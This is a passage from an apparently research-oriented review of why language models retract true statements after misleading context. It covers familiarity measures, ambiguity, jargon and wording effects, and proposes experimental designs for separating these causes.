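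The technical theme may reflect the contents of the dictionary more than a general weakness with technical terms. Science and engineering exams are full of specialist vocabulary, but models change few of their answers on these exams. Pseudomonas is also one of the best-known genera of bacteria, so a model has probably read a lot about it.

Among the studies covered here, only P-StaT sorts answer changes by how rare a word is or whether a name is ambiguous. The closest other evidence on rarity is from Xu et al., who found that facts a model handles consistently are more stable, but a model can be inconsistent about common things too. Geopolitical ambiguity has the least support of any theme. It appears in one domain and six models, and Dededo is the only published example.

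Yang and Jia may have found an effect related to the borderline theme, but in the opposite direction. In P-StaT, models withdraw true statements that are close to the borderline, whereas here a near fit might lead a model to keep a false one. For example, Hillary Clinton nearly fits a request for a politician born in New York City because she represented New York in the Senate, much as Sri Lanka is a plausible wrong country for a city in Bangladesh.

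This is only a guess, because Yang and Jia report their results by question set and not by how closely each answer fits. Researchers could test it by sorting the wrong answers from their study by whether the person named had some other connection to the city, such as a job or a home there, and comparing how often the model retracted each kind.

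## Whether unfamiliarity explains retraction

Rare or obscure concepts are the most widespread theme among the statements that models withdrew in P-StaT. The same models also withdrew more true statements after claims about invented names than after claims from fiction. Together, these findings don't establish that unfamiliarity makes models retract, because the first concerns the withdrawn statement and the second concerns the text before it, and either could hold without the other.

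After reading 100 claims about invented cities, a model might stop accepting that Surat is in India, although Surat is a very large city that the model has probably read about many times. Only the context is unfamiliar in that case. Another model might retract a statement about Reggane, a small town in Algeria, after almost any context, because it barely knew the fact.

Dies and colleagues varied only the context, and each model judged the same true statements every time. The experiment can therefore show that some contexts cause more retractions than others, but not that models retract obscure statements more often. The claim about obscure statements rests on the themes, which lack base rates.

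The researchers calculated familiarity scores from individual statements and knew which statements each model had withdrawn, which was most of what they needed to test whether unfamiliarity explains retraction. But they averaged the scores by type of statement (True, Fictional, Synthetic and so on) and never compared the scores of withdrawn true statements with those of kept ones.

### The familiarity score

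The score uses the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that name a statement's objects, such as "Paris", "asthma", or "violin" and "string". Each probability depends on the words before the token.

familiarity = sum of the object tokens' probabilities ÷ number of object tokens

Dies and colleagues left out the other words because phrases that all the statements share, such as "is located in", would have dominated the average. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

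| Domain | True | False | Fictional | Fictional (T) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Medicine | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.034 |
| Words | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

All 21 models gave the Synthetic statements the lowest scores in every domain, as one would expect for names that a program made up. Llama's Fictional score is eight or nine times its Synthetic score for cities and words, but less than twice as high for medicine. This puts Fictional drugs and diseases much closer to Synthetic ones than to real ones, so the medical test hardly compares familiar with unfamiliar material.

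This could explain why Synthetic and Fictional contexts had such similar effects in medicine. But the fictional claims that are true in their story have a medical score of 0.105, three times the Synthetic score. In the 16-model version of the study, these claims also did no less damage than the full Fictional set.

Familiarity also can't explain why models withdrew more word statements after one Synthetic set than after the other, because both sets have almost the same score in every model.

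Part of the Fictional score probably comes from real names. Some Fictional statements pair an invented name with a real place or category: Quahog is in Rhode Island, Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and a snozzberry is a type of berry. The Synthetic statement that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates uses two invented names. If the score covers both names in a pair, as the "violin" and "string" example suggests, Llama's 0.182 for fictional cities may come more from Rhode Island than from Quahog. This wouldn't apply to the published medical example, which pairs two fictional names, "The Trump Virus" and "Xenovirus Takis-B".

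### What else moves the score

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, tend to keep common words whole and break rare names into pieces. A model might give "Paris", a single token, a probability of 0.02. "Székesfehérvár", if split into four pieces, might get probabilities of 0.001, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, since the rest of the name is easy to guess after the first piece. Its score would be the average of the four, 0.60, which is thirty times the score of "Paris", even though the model is about 40 times less likely to write the whole name.

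A model needs some familiarity with Hungarian cities to guess the rest of Székesfehérvár, but it can complete many drug names without having read much about the drug, because they end in standard pieces such as "-mycin". This may be one reason medical statements have the highest scores, although in the 16-model version the models accepted fewer of the true medical statements at baseline than of the true city statements.

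The results for Mistral 7B are more direct evidence that something besides exposure affects the score. Its chat version scored the two Synthetic medical sets at 0.058 and 0.031, and its base version gave nearly the same figures. In the other 19 models, the two sets differ by at most 0.001. No model should have seen any of these names, so Mistral's gap probably comes from how its tokeniser handles their spelling.

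The score also depends on the wording of the sentence. After "is indicated for the treatment of", the next words are likely to name a disease, and there are fairly few common ones. After "Dostab is a", almost any noun could follow. Word definitions would therefore tend to score lower than medical statements even if the training data covered both equally often.

The near-tie between true and false statements probably arises because about half the statements in each group contain "not". A model that knows where Surat is should find "India" much more likely than the name of a wrong country. But "The city of Surat is not located in India" is false and names the expected country, while a true statement with "not" in it names a wrong one. An average over both forms therefore can't distinguish knowing a fact from having seen the names in it.

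Anyone using the score to compare withdrawn statements with kept ones should therefore treat positive and negated statements separately. Otherwise a true negated statement could look unfamiliar just because it names the wrong country.

True statements score highest in medicine and lowest for words. After Synthetic contexts in the 16-model version, the models also withdrew the largest share of their accepted statements in medicine and the smallest for words. If the scores are taken at face value and models mostly withdrew unfamiliar statements, the order of withdrawals should be the reverse. A comparison of three domains with different templates isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the claim about unfamiliar statements.

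### Page views and counts in training text

A measure from outside the model avoids some of these problems. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in training text. They built PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure, and linked low popularity to wrong answers.

Page views and token probabilities agree fairly well. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them in 22 models, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each name when the name appeared without a question. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, where 1 means that both measures rank the names identically. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models and was higher for larger ones. At a correlation of 0.70, page views account for only about half of the variation in the ranks.

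Taking logs also makes the score less sensitive to long names. In the made-up example above, the geometric mean for Székesfehérvár is 0.15, which is over seven times the figure for Paris, down from thirty times. Leaving out the surrounding sentence also removes the template's influence, so this version would have suited P-StaT better.

Page views measure what people look up, which can differ from what appears in a model's training text. For example, an actor in a new series may attract millions of views after a model's training has ended. Counting mentions in the training text is more direct, but possible only when developers publish that text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo models, and found a strong correlation between mentions and Wikipedia popularity. This suggests that page views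 are a reasonable guide to exposure on average.

Searching for an entity's name is an unreliable way to count its mentions. A search for "Lima" finds both the Peruvian capital and the city in Ohio, and misses passages that refer to either city by another name. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a method for finding mentions of a particular entity. For 60 entities from PopQA, at least 95% of the first 1,000 passages it retrieved were about the right one. It found more passages than a search for standard names did for all but the most heavily linked entities, which make up 0.3% of the entities in Wikipedia. For the rarest entities it found only a few more, but there may be only a few to find. A name search is therefore least reliable for obscure names, which matter most to the claim about withdrawn statements.

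Combining several statistics doesn't necessarily help. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual errors, builds its popularity measure from page views, links, page length and other counts. It then adjusts for the type of entity, using the average scores on questions about each type. That may be a sensible way to estimate how hard a question is, but it builds past performance into the measure, so a researcher who used the measure to predict errors would partly be relying on earlier error rates.

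For retraction, the best measure would be how often the training text connects the two halves of a statement. "Lima" is a common name, but a model may rarely have read that there is a Lima in Ohio. The developers of the P-StaT models haven't published their full training text, so page views are the practical choice for them. Yang and Jia's experiments include Olmo 2 7B, whose training text is public, so researchers could count mentions of the names it retracted.

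### Features that respond to known names

A model's activations may also encode whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

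Each feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked across all four types of entity and came from the model's middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and Anthon, a city the model did not recognise.

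To test what these features do, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the activations made the model refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more.

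This is good evidence that recognition affects refusal, though the intervention was large, with an added vector about twice the size of the activations. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features had less influence on questions about knowledge itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got completely wrong, and steering changed this only a little. So a model can contain a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still claim to know it when asked.

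These features don't measure exposure alone, because the researchers classified entities as known or unknown by the model's answers. A name the model had read many times without learning any of the tested facts would count as unknown. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on those titles, which suggests that exposure plays a part.

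*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal workings of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the study found that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for things it knows suppress this default. The suppression can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question, and the model then makes something up.

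Both accounts concern the decision to answer, which comes before there is anything to retract. But researchers could measure the same features on P-StaT, which includes Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If the unknown-entity feature is more active on withdrawn true statements than on kept ones, that would support the claim about unfamiliar statements. If it is also more active than usual on a real city that follows 100 invented ones, the unfamiliar context would be changing how the model processes a familiar name, which would help explain why it withdraws facts about places like Surat.

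### When a familiar name misleads

Familiarity predicts errors fairly well on average, but it also changes the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted subjects into three groups by page views and divided wrong answers into those that draw on what the model has learned about the subject and those that don't. Giving a famous person's home city as their birthplace is an error of the first kind.

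| Subjects | Right | Wrong, linked to the subject | Wrong, no such link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Between the least-viewed and most-viewed subjects, the total error rate falls from 95% to 48%, but the linked errors become 14 times as common. Their share of all errors rises from about 1% to 29%. Popularity can't separate these errors from right answers, because both become more common as page views rise.

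More recent models don't all become more accurate as subjects become better known. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how many of the facts about an entity a model could produce (recall) and what share of its claims were right (precision), using 200 entities in each of three popularity groups. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both, with recall rising from 0.35 to 0.47 and precision from 0.37 to 0.48. Llama 4 Scout changed little on either. Popularity here means the number of statements about each entity in Wikidata, so part of the difference between groups could come from how completely Wikidata covers them.

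A preference for famous names can also affect which answer a model chooses. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* notes that the correct option in multiple-choice questions is often less popular than the wrong ones. If models have the same preference in conversation, a user may get one to abandon a correct but obscure answer by suggesting a famous alternative, without giving any evidence for it.

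The evidence on answer changes is indirect. Xu et al. found that facts a model handles consistently survive distracting text better, but consistency is only loosely related to how often a model has read something. Confidence, another possible proxy for familiarity, predicted answer changes poorly in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. *What happens when you train models on false facts* likewise reports that extreme confidence in a statement doesn't guarantee stability, although the pressure there came from further training rather than a challenge.

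Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the unprompted retractions in Yang and Jia's study, because the models had relevant knowledge about every wrong name in the test, whether or not they retracted it.

If familiarity does affect retraction, it may make models keep their answers about well-known things, whether right or wrong. Hillary Clinton is very familiar, and a strong association with New York could lead a model to accept her as an answer when it should reject her. The same tendency would help it keep true statements about Paris or Surat when the context changes. P-StaT's withdrawal rate covers only true statements, so a model that relied only on familiarity would look stable by that measure even if it never retracted a mistake about something familiar.

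## Telling ambiguity, jargon and wording apart from unfamiliarity

The model withdrew the statement that pseudomonas is a genus of bacteria, which Dies and colleagues list under technical terminology. But the word is also rare outside biology and medicine, and the sentence template may have made the statement read oddly. Clustering can't show which of these mattered. It would be better to change one feature of the statement at a time and see whether the model still withdraws it.

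| Suspected cause | What to change | Original statement | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase it | The city of Dededo Village is located in Guam. | Dededo is a village in Guam. |
| Jargon | Use the common name | Varicella is a contagious disease. | Chickenpox is a contagious disease. |
| Ambiguity | Add the missing detail | Lima is in the United States. | Lima (the smaller city, not Peru's capital) is in the United States. |
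| Unfamiliarity | Supply a relevant fact | Reggane is located in Algeria. | Reggane is in Adrar Province. Reggane is located in Algeria. |

The change that addresses the actual cause should stop the retraction, while the others should make little difference. Supplying a fact is the least specific test, because extra information can help with almost any difficulty. The paraphrase adds no information, so it makes sense to start there and supply a fact only if nothing else has worked.

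These tests are for true statements. When the model has given a wrong answer, a retraction is the right outcome, so removing the obstacle should produce one. For example, a model that fails to retract its claim that Hillary Clinton is a New Yorker should retract it after reading that she was born in Chicago.

### Ambiguity and the entropy split

A model can be unsure about "Lima is in the United States" because it doesn't know which Lima the sentence refers to, or because it doesn't know where the place is. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, describe a way to separate the two. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when a model gives "true" a probability of 0.5 and 0.29 bits when the probability is 0.95 or 0.05. They then ask the model about several clarified versions of the question and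 split the total:

total entropy = average entropy after clarification + the part that clarification removes

Suppose the model gives a claim about Lima a 0.95 probability of being true if Lima is the city in Ohio and 0.05 if it is the capital of Peru. If the two readings are equally likely, the average probability is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Clarifying which Lima is meant leaves 0.29 bits under either reading, so 0.71 bits come from the ambiguity. If the model gives a claim about an obscure town a probability of 0.5 however the claim is clarified, the total entropy is also 1 bit, but clarification removes none of it.

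| Statement | Probability of "true" under each reading | Total entropy | Left after clarification | Due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, both cities known | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Obscure town | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lima, only the capital known | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The last row may be closest to what happens in P-StaT. A model that has read little about Lima, Ohio, is unsure which Lima the sentence refers to and also unsure about the Ohio city itself. Both causes are present, so the split gives a mixed result.

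Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They sampled ten answers at a time and had a language model group the ones that meant the same thing. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. The part of the entropy due to ambiguity separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of the answers to the original question and 0.550 for asking the model whether the question was ambiguous.

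GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for that test. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898. The method therefore seems to work well when it is given the possible readings, and finding them seems to be the harder part. Finding them should be fairly easy for P-StaT, because the database behind the city statements lists cities that share a name, and the dictionary lists each word's meanings.

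**Wording in the ambiguity figure.** Clear questions should have almost no entropy due to ambiguity, but with GPT-4's clarifications they averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. This may be partly because every clarification also changes the wording. In a separate test, Hou and colleagues had the model only rephrase ordinary factual questions. The entropy of the combined answers averaged 0.58 for questions the model got right and 1.18 for those it got wrong, about twice the 0.29 and 0.56 measured with the original wording. Combining answers from several versions may raise the measured entropy a little even if wording has no effect, but this increase is large.

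Researchers could correct for this by repeating the split with paraphrases that keep the ambiguity. If clarifications remove 0.71 bits and paraphrases remove 0.15, about 0.56 bits come from the ambiguity.

The entropy left after clarification is not a pure measure of ignorance either. Hou and colleagues treat it as one by assuming that ambiguity is the only reason a well-informed model would be uncertain. That assumption fails for questions such as whether colic counts as pain, where experts could disagree even after every clarification.

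The split can also find uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's answer to the original sentence, because the total is the average over the clarified versions. A model that always interprets "Lima" as the capital of Peru would give "Lima is in the United States" a probability of 0.05 and look quite certain, but the average over the two readings would still be 0.5. The statement is ambiguous, but the model rejects it because it consistently uses the wrong reading.

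For this reason, and because uncertainty predicted unprompted retraction poorly in Yang and Jia's experiments, the split should only supplement the direct test. If a model stops withdrawing the statement about Lima once the sentence specifies the smaller city, ambiguity probably contributed. The added detail shouldn't mention Ohio, since that would give the model the missing fact that there is a Lima in the United States.

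### Jargon and name swaps

Most of the evidence on swapping technical and common names comes from medicine, because many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, had physicians match generic and brand names for the same drugs, then swapped them in two sets of medical exam questions. The models' performance fell by 1% to 10%.

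That fall could come from memorisation rather than a failure to recognise the new names. Gallifant and colleagues found that the exam questions appear in widely used training datasets, so a model may have memorised some of them with the original names. Swapping the names would then produce a question that no longer matches the memorised version. The same could happen with P-StaT's statements if models were trained on the databases that supplied them.

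More recent models are also sensitive to names, at least in fiction. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models can recognise insincere politeness in dialogue. The study renamed the characters in 508 questions without changing their ranks, relationships or words. It used two sets of new names so that the result wouldn't depend on a single choice. A base model and three larger ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points of accuracy on average. Another model, CPR, kept its overall accuracy. Nothing in the questions depended on the original names, so the four models that lost accuracy may have been relying partly on what they had learned about the characters elsewhere.

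A drug's brand name isn't always its common name. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the drug names that models used when giving mental-health advice to clinicians, caregivers and patients. For each drug, the table shows what share of the answers mentioning it used the brand name, alone or with the generic name.

| Drug | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
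| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Among answers to patients, 873 used only "sertraline" and 29 only "Zoloft", while 134 used only "Vyvanse" and 61 only "lisdexamfetamine". Replacing the generic name with the brand name would therefore make the wording rarer for sertraline but more common for lisdexamfetamine. Averaging over many drugs could hide both effects.

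The table also suggests that a brand name can make a question seem to come from a patient. If a model is more cautious with patients, swapping the names could change its answer even when both are equally familiar to it. Stating in both versions who is asking would remove most of this difference.

Technical names often contain clues to what they refer to. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compared real drug names, invented names containing real drug-name parts, and nonsense words without such parts. Models were more likely to treat the invented names as real drugs than the nonsense words, and tended to assign them to the class suggested by the name part. They sometimes did this even with "tablecillin", which combines "table" with the ending of "penicillin". In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models.

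So a model may accept a true statement about an unfamiliar drug because the ending of the drug's name reveals the answer. Replacing that name with a brand name removes the clue, and the model might then withdraw the statement even though the new name is less technical. Names can also mislead models. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs when identifying their ingredients.

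Using several names for each drug helps separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of technical language in general. *ColdDDI* (2026), which tests predictions of drug interactions, replaces both drug names with up to three synonyms from DrugBank and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. A model that identifies the drugs correctly should give nearly the same prediction each time.

A regression can adjust for features such as the length of a name. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* did this for small specialist models, not chatbots. For one of them, the odds of a correct prediction were 0.883 times as high for a brand name as for a generic name of the same length. On a second test set, of terms outside the model's vocabulary, the ratio was 0.528. If the model were right on 80% of generic names, these ratios would mean it was right on about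 78% and 68% of brand names. The larger gap on the second set suggests that whether a name is brand or generic may matter more when the name is unfamiliar, although the two sets also came from different sources.

None of these studies measured retraction. Researchers could do this by giving the model the technical and common versions of a statement, each with and without the 100 invented claims, and comparing how often it withdraws each version. If it withdraws the technical version more often, even when the technical term is at least as frequent in training text, jargon is a likely cause. For example, "femur" is probably more common in writing than "thighbone", so rarity would be unlikely to explain why a model withdrew the "femur" version more often.

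### Rephrasing and negation

Yang and Jia provide the clearest evidence that wording affects unprompted retraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same prefilled Wikidata answers after differently worded requests, such as these for a footballer from Naples. The counts and d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

| Request | Wrong answers retracted (of 601) | Right answers retracted (of 601) | d′ |
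|---|---|---|---|
| "Name an association football player who was born in Naples, Italy." | 155 (25.8%) | 17 (2.8%) | 1.26 |
| The same, as "Can you name…?" | 277 (46.1%) | 31 (5.2%) | 1.53 |
| The same, as "Which…?", followed by "Just name one." | 35 (5.8%) | 3 (0.5%) | 1.01 |
| The original, after a false sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace | 284 (47.3%) | 65 (10.8%) | 1.17 |

Recall was eight times as high with "Can you name" as with "Just name one", although the model, the answers and the facts were the same, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) changed much less than its rate of retraction, though the d′ for "Just name one" is imprecise because it depends on only three right answers. The wording seems mainly to have changed how readily the model retracts any answer.

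"Just name one" may not be a true paraphrase, since it asks for only a name. With the original request, the model already put a full stop or ended its turn immediately after 74% of the answers. Asking for a single name would probably make this more common and leave less room for a retraction. Yang and Jia didn't report how often this happened with the rephrased requests, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

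The sentence about Obama raised recall by about as much as "Can you name" did, but it also led the model to retract more than twice as many right answers. The sentence falsely places his birth in New York City, which may have made the model more likely to treat answers as false. Or the sentence may simply have led the model to write about birthplaces. Testing a true sentence about somebody's birthplace would help separate these explanations.

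With every wording, steering the model towards belief still reduced recall to below 3%, and steering it towards disbelief raised recall above 83%. Momentary belief therefore affects retraction whatever the wording. But Yang and Jia didn't publish probe readings for the rephrased requests, so we can't tell whether the wording changed the model's belief or only what it wrote next.

Negation is another way to check the effect of wording, as long as both versions concern the same fact. For example, a model that knows where Rajshahi is should accept "Rajshahi is in Bangladesh" and reject "Rajshahi is not in Bangladesh". Pairing the first statement with "Rajshahi is not in Sri Lanka" is a weaker test, because that statement is also true and a model could accept it without having heard of the city.

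Suppose the model withdraws the positive statement after reading the invented claims. If it also stops calling the negated statement false, its judgement about the fact has probably weakened, or it has become more inclined to answer "neither". If it still calls the negated statement false, the withdrawal depends on the wording.

The option probabilities can reveal subtler inconsistencies. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the positive statement, it should give "true" about 0.1 for the negation. If it gives 0.8 instead, it accepts both, and its initial "belief" in the positive statement may have been little more than a tendency to agree. P-StaT has nearly 1,400 city statements of each kind (true and false, positive and negated), so researchers could run much of this check without writing new ones.

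Several paraphrases of each statement are better than one, since any single paraphrase could be oddly worded or change the meaning. In one of P-StaT's examples, the star Rigel is described as "binary" and as a "double star", which look like synonyms. But astronomers use "binary" for stars that orbit each other, while the stars in a double star may only look close together from Earth. People who know the subject should therefore check that the paraphrases mean the same thing.

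### Supplying the missing fact

If a model withdraws a statement because it was trained on too little text about the subject, giving it a relevant fact should help. The fact shouldn't repeat the statement, because the model could then copy the answer. For example, if the statement is that Reggane is in Algeria, a researcher could tell the model that Reggane is in Adrar Province. This works only if the model has learned that Adrar Province is in Algeria.

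*ColdDDI* has a result of this kind for a small Llama model trained to predict drug interactions. Adding descriptions of the drugs to their names raised the model's main score from 0.685 to 0.734. The gain is nearly twice the standard deviation across three training runs, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Each description also adds several kinds of information at once, so the result can't show which fact the model lacked.

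A false statement makes a useful control. If researchers falsely place Reggane in a province of Mozambique, a model that knows the town well should be less likely to change its answer than one that doesn't. But models often follow the surrounding text even when they know it is wrong, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model didn't know where Reggane is. Asking for the town's location several times in fresh conversations would separately measure what the model knows.

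Researchers also need statements that a model has almost certainly not learned. P-StaT uses invented names, but claims about them are never true, so a model can't withdraw a true belief about them. *CLINIC* (2025) uses real drugs approved in 2025, after the tested models' training had ended. These drugs are a better source of unfamiliar true statements, though some of their names may still appear in the training text because companies usually name drugs years before approval.

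Familiarity with a name is different from familiarity with a fact. A model may have read a great deal about doxycycline but little about one particular infection that it treats. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) sorts drug–disease facts in a way that captures this difference:

- The text about the drug names the disease, either exactly or by an alternative name.
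- It names only a broader category of disease.
- It names neither.

With this method, researchers could compare statements about the same drug, keeping the familiarity of its name constant. If models withdraw a statement more often when the drug's text never names the disease, then the missing fact matters, not just the rarity of the drug's name. The middle group could also help explain the qualifier theme, because a model that has read only about "bacterial infections" may be unsure about a specific infection.

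### A study that crosses the causes

Rare words in existing datasets are often technical too, so the effects of rarity and jargon are hard to separate. A crossed design solves this by including every combination of rare or common and technical or non-technical words. The percentages below are invented withdrawal rates under three possible explanations.

| Type of statement | Example | Only rarity matters | Only technical language matters | Only the combination matters |
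|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and plain | A violin is a musical instrument. | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Common and technical | Salmonella is a genus of bacteria. | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Rare and plain | A rooftree is a beam in a roof. | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Rare and technical | Zymomonas is a genus of bacteria. | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A study with only violins and Zymomonas would find 20% and 50% under all three explanations. Salmonella and rooftrees are what separate them.

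Pseudomonas is harder to classify because it is rare in everyday writing but common in medical text. Researchers should therefore measure how often the word appears in a large collection of text instead of judging by eye that it is rare. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of whether models go along with illogical medical requests, used this approach. It began with 550 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, and ranked the generic names by how often they appear in four large collections of training text. In the preprint, the researchers chose 50 drugs from five frequency bands, from the ten most common to those ranked around 400th. A study of jargon would also need to count the brand names, because a drug with a common generic name may have a rare brand name.

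**Pseudomonas in detail.** Pseudomonas has no everyday name, so the usual swap for jargon isn't possible. Researchers can instead simplify the other half of the statement. P-StaT's templates produce either "Pseudomonas is a bacteria genus" or "Pseudomonas is a type of bacteria genus". The second is odd, because pseudomonas is a single genus and not a type of genus. These versions would test the possible causes, starting from that wording:

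| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pseudomonas is a genus of bacteria. | Odd wording |
| Pseudomonas is a group of bacteria. | The technical word "genus" |
| Pseudomonas aeruginosa and Pseudomonas putida are bacteria. Pseudomonas is a genus of bacteria. | A missing fact |
| Salmonella enterica and Salmonella bongori are bacteria. Pseudomonas is a genus of bacteria. | Extra text on the same topic, without the fact |

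If the model keeps the statement in its first reworded form, the template probably caused the retraction. If the model keeps the statement only when "genus" is removed, technical language is the more likely cause. If the sentence about pseudomonas species helps but the one about salmonella doesn't, the model probably lacked, or failed to use, a fact about pseudomonas. One statement can't establish the cause for the whole theme, so the researchers should repeat this with many other genera, including some much rarer ones.

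The full design would cross familiarity, ambiguity and technical language to give eight kinds of facts, with two phrasings of each, for 16 combinations. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the withdrawal rate from 50% to 40%, it would need about 385 facts in each group compared. A fall from 50% to 30% would take about 90. Testing more models can't make up for having too few facts, because all the models would be tested on the same ones.

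Each true statement should also have a false partner, to reveal whether a context simply makes the model answer "neither" more often.

The researchers could then estimate all the effects together with a logistic regression:

log-odds of withdrawal = b₀ + b₁(rare) + b₂(technical) + b₃(ambiguous) + b₄(odd wording) + b₅(rare and technical) + fact effect + model effect

Each b measures how much a feature changes the log-odds when the others stay the same. For example, if rarity multiplies the odds of withdrawal by four, a rate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The "rare and technical" term measures any extra effect of combining the two features, which is the question with pseudomonas. In practice, "rare" would be a scale based on frequency, not a yes/no label.

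The regression includes a fact effect because versions of the same fact aren't independent and some facts are harder than others. The model effect accounts for some models withdrawing everything more readily than others do. The fact effects should be random, which means the regression treats the facts as a sample from a larger population. A fixed effect for each fact would absorb all the differences in familiarity, because a fact's familiarity is the same in all its versions.

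Using only statements that the model initially accepts could also distort the result. If it accepts few rare technical statements, those few are probably the most familiar ones, which would make the group look more stable than it is. A second regression should therefore include every statement and measure how much the probability of "true" changes between the two contexts. This would also capture changes that a count of withdrawals misses, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

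Some withdrawals will stop even if nothing relevant has changed. P-StaT's 100 invented claims are a random sample, and a different sample might lead the model to withdraw different statements. Each test therefore needs a repeat with the original statement and a new sample of claims. Running exactly the same prompt again would give the same result, because P-StaT picks the most probable option.

Suppose a model withdraws 100 statements. It keeps 30 of them with a new sample of claims, 35 when an irrelevant sentence is also added, and 55 when a clarification of the same length is added instead. Only about 20 of those 55 can be attributed to the clarification, since the model keeps 35 with the irrelevant sentence. Without the first two conditions, all 55 would seem to be cases of ambiguity.

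Yang and Jia's results indicate how much unprompted retraction can vary by chance. When they sampled Llama's continuations at random in three runs, recall averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, which is much smaller than the effect of rephrasing the request. If every wrong answer had the same 31% chance of retraction in each run, the standard deviation would be about 1.9 points. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently retracts some answers and keeps others, although three runs are too few to be sure. Publishing the results for each answer would show which ones.

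### Causes that remain mixed

Even this design can't fully separate technical language from unfamiliarity. Replacing "chickenpox" with "varicella" makes the wording both more technical and less familiar. Pairs like "femur" and "thighbone", in which the technical word is more common, may be too few or too unusual to represent jargon in general. Frequency counts also don't measure how the model encountered a word. The model may have read "pseudomonas" thousands of times in hospital reports that never explain what it is.

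Ambiguity and unfamiliarity also overlap. Making the lesser-known Lima famous would remove much of the difficulty, even though the name would stay just as ambiguous.

Researchers can vary wording, clarification and name swaps while keeping the fact the same, so they can test the effects of each by experiment. They can't vary familiarity this way in a finished model, because its training data either included the fact or didn't. Comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar facts therefore depend on matching. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses can't fully separate familiarity from related factors, such as how well the training data covers a subject.

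Training a model on invented facts would be a more direct test. Researchers could invent a set of bacteria, give half of them technical names and half plain ones, and train copies of a model on texts that mention each one once, ten times or 100 times. By changing which bacteria appear most often in each copy, they could vary familiarity without changing the names or the facts. If the model then withdrew its descriptions of the rarely mentioned bacteria but not of the others, whatever their names, unfamiliarity would be the cause. The result might not apply fully to facts from a model's original training, which may have appeared in many more forms over a much longer period.
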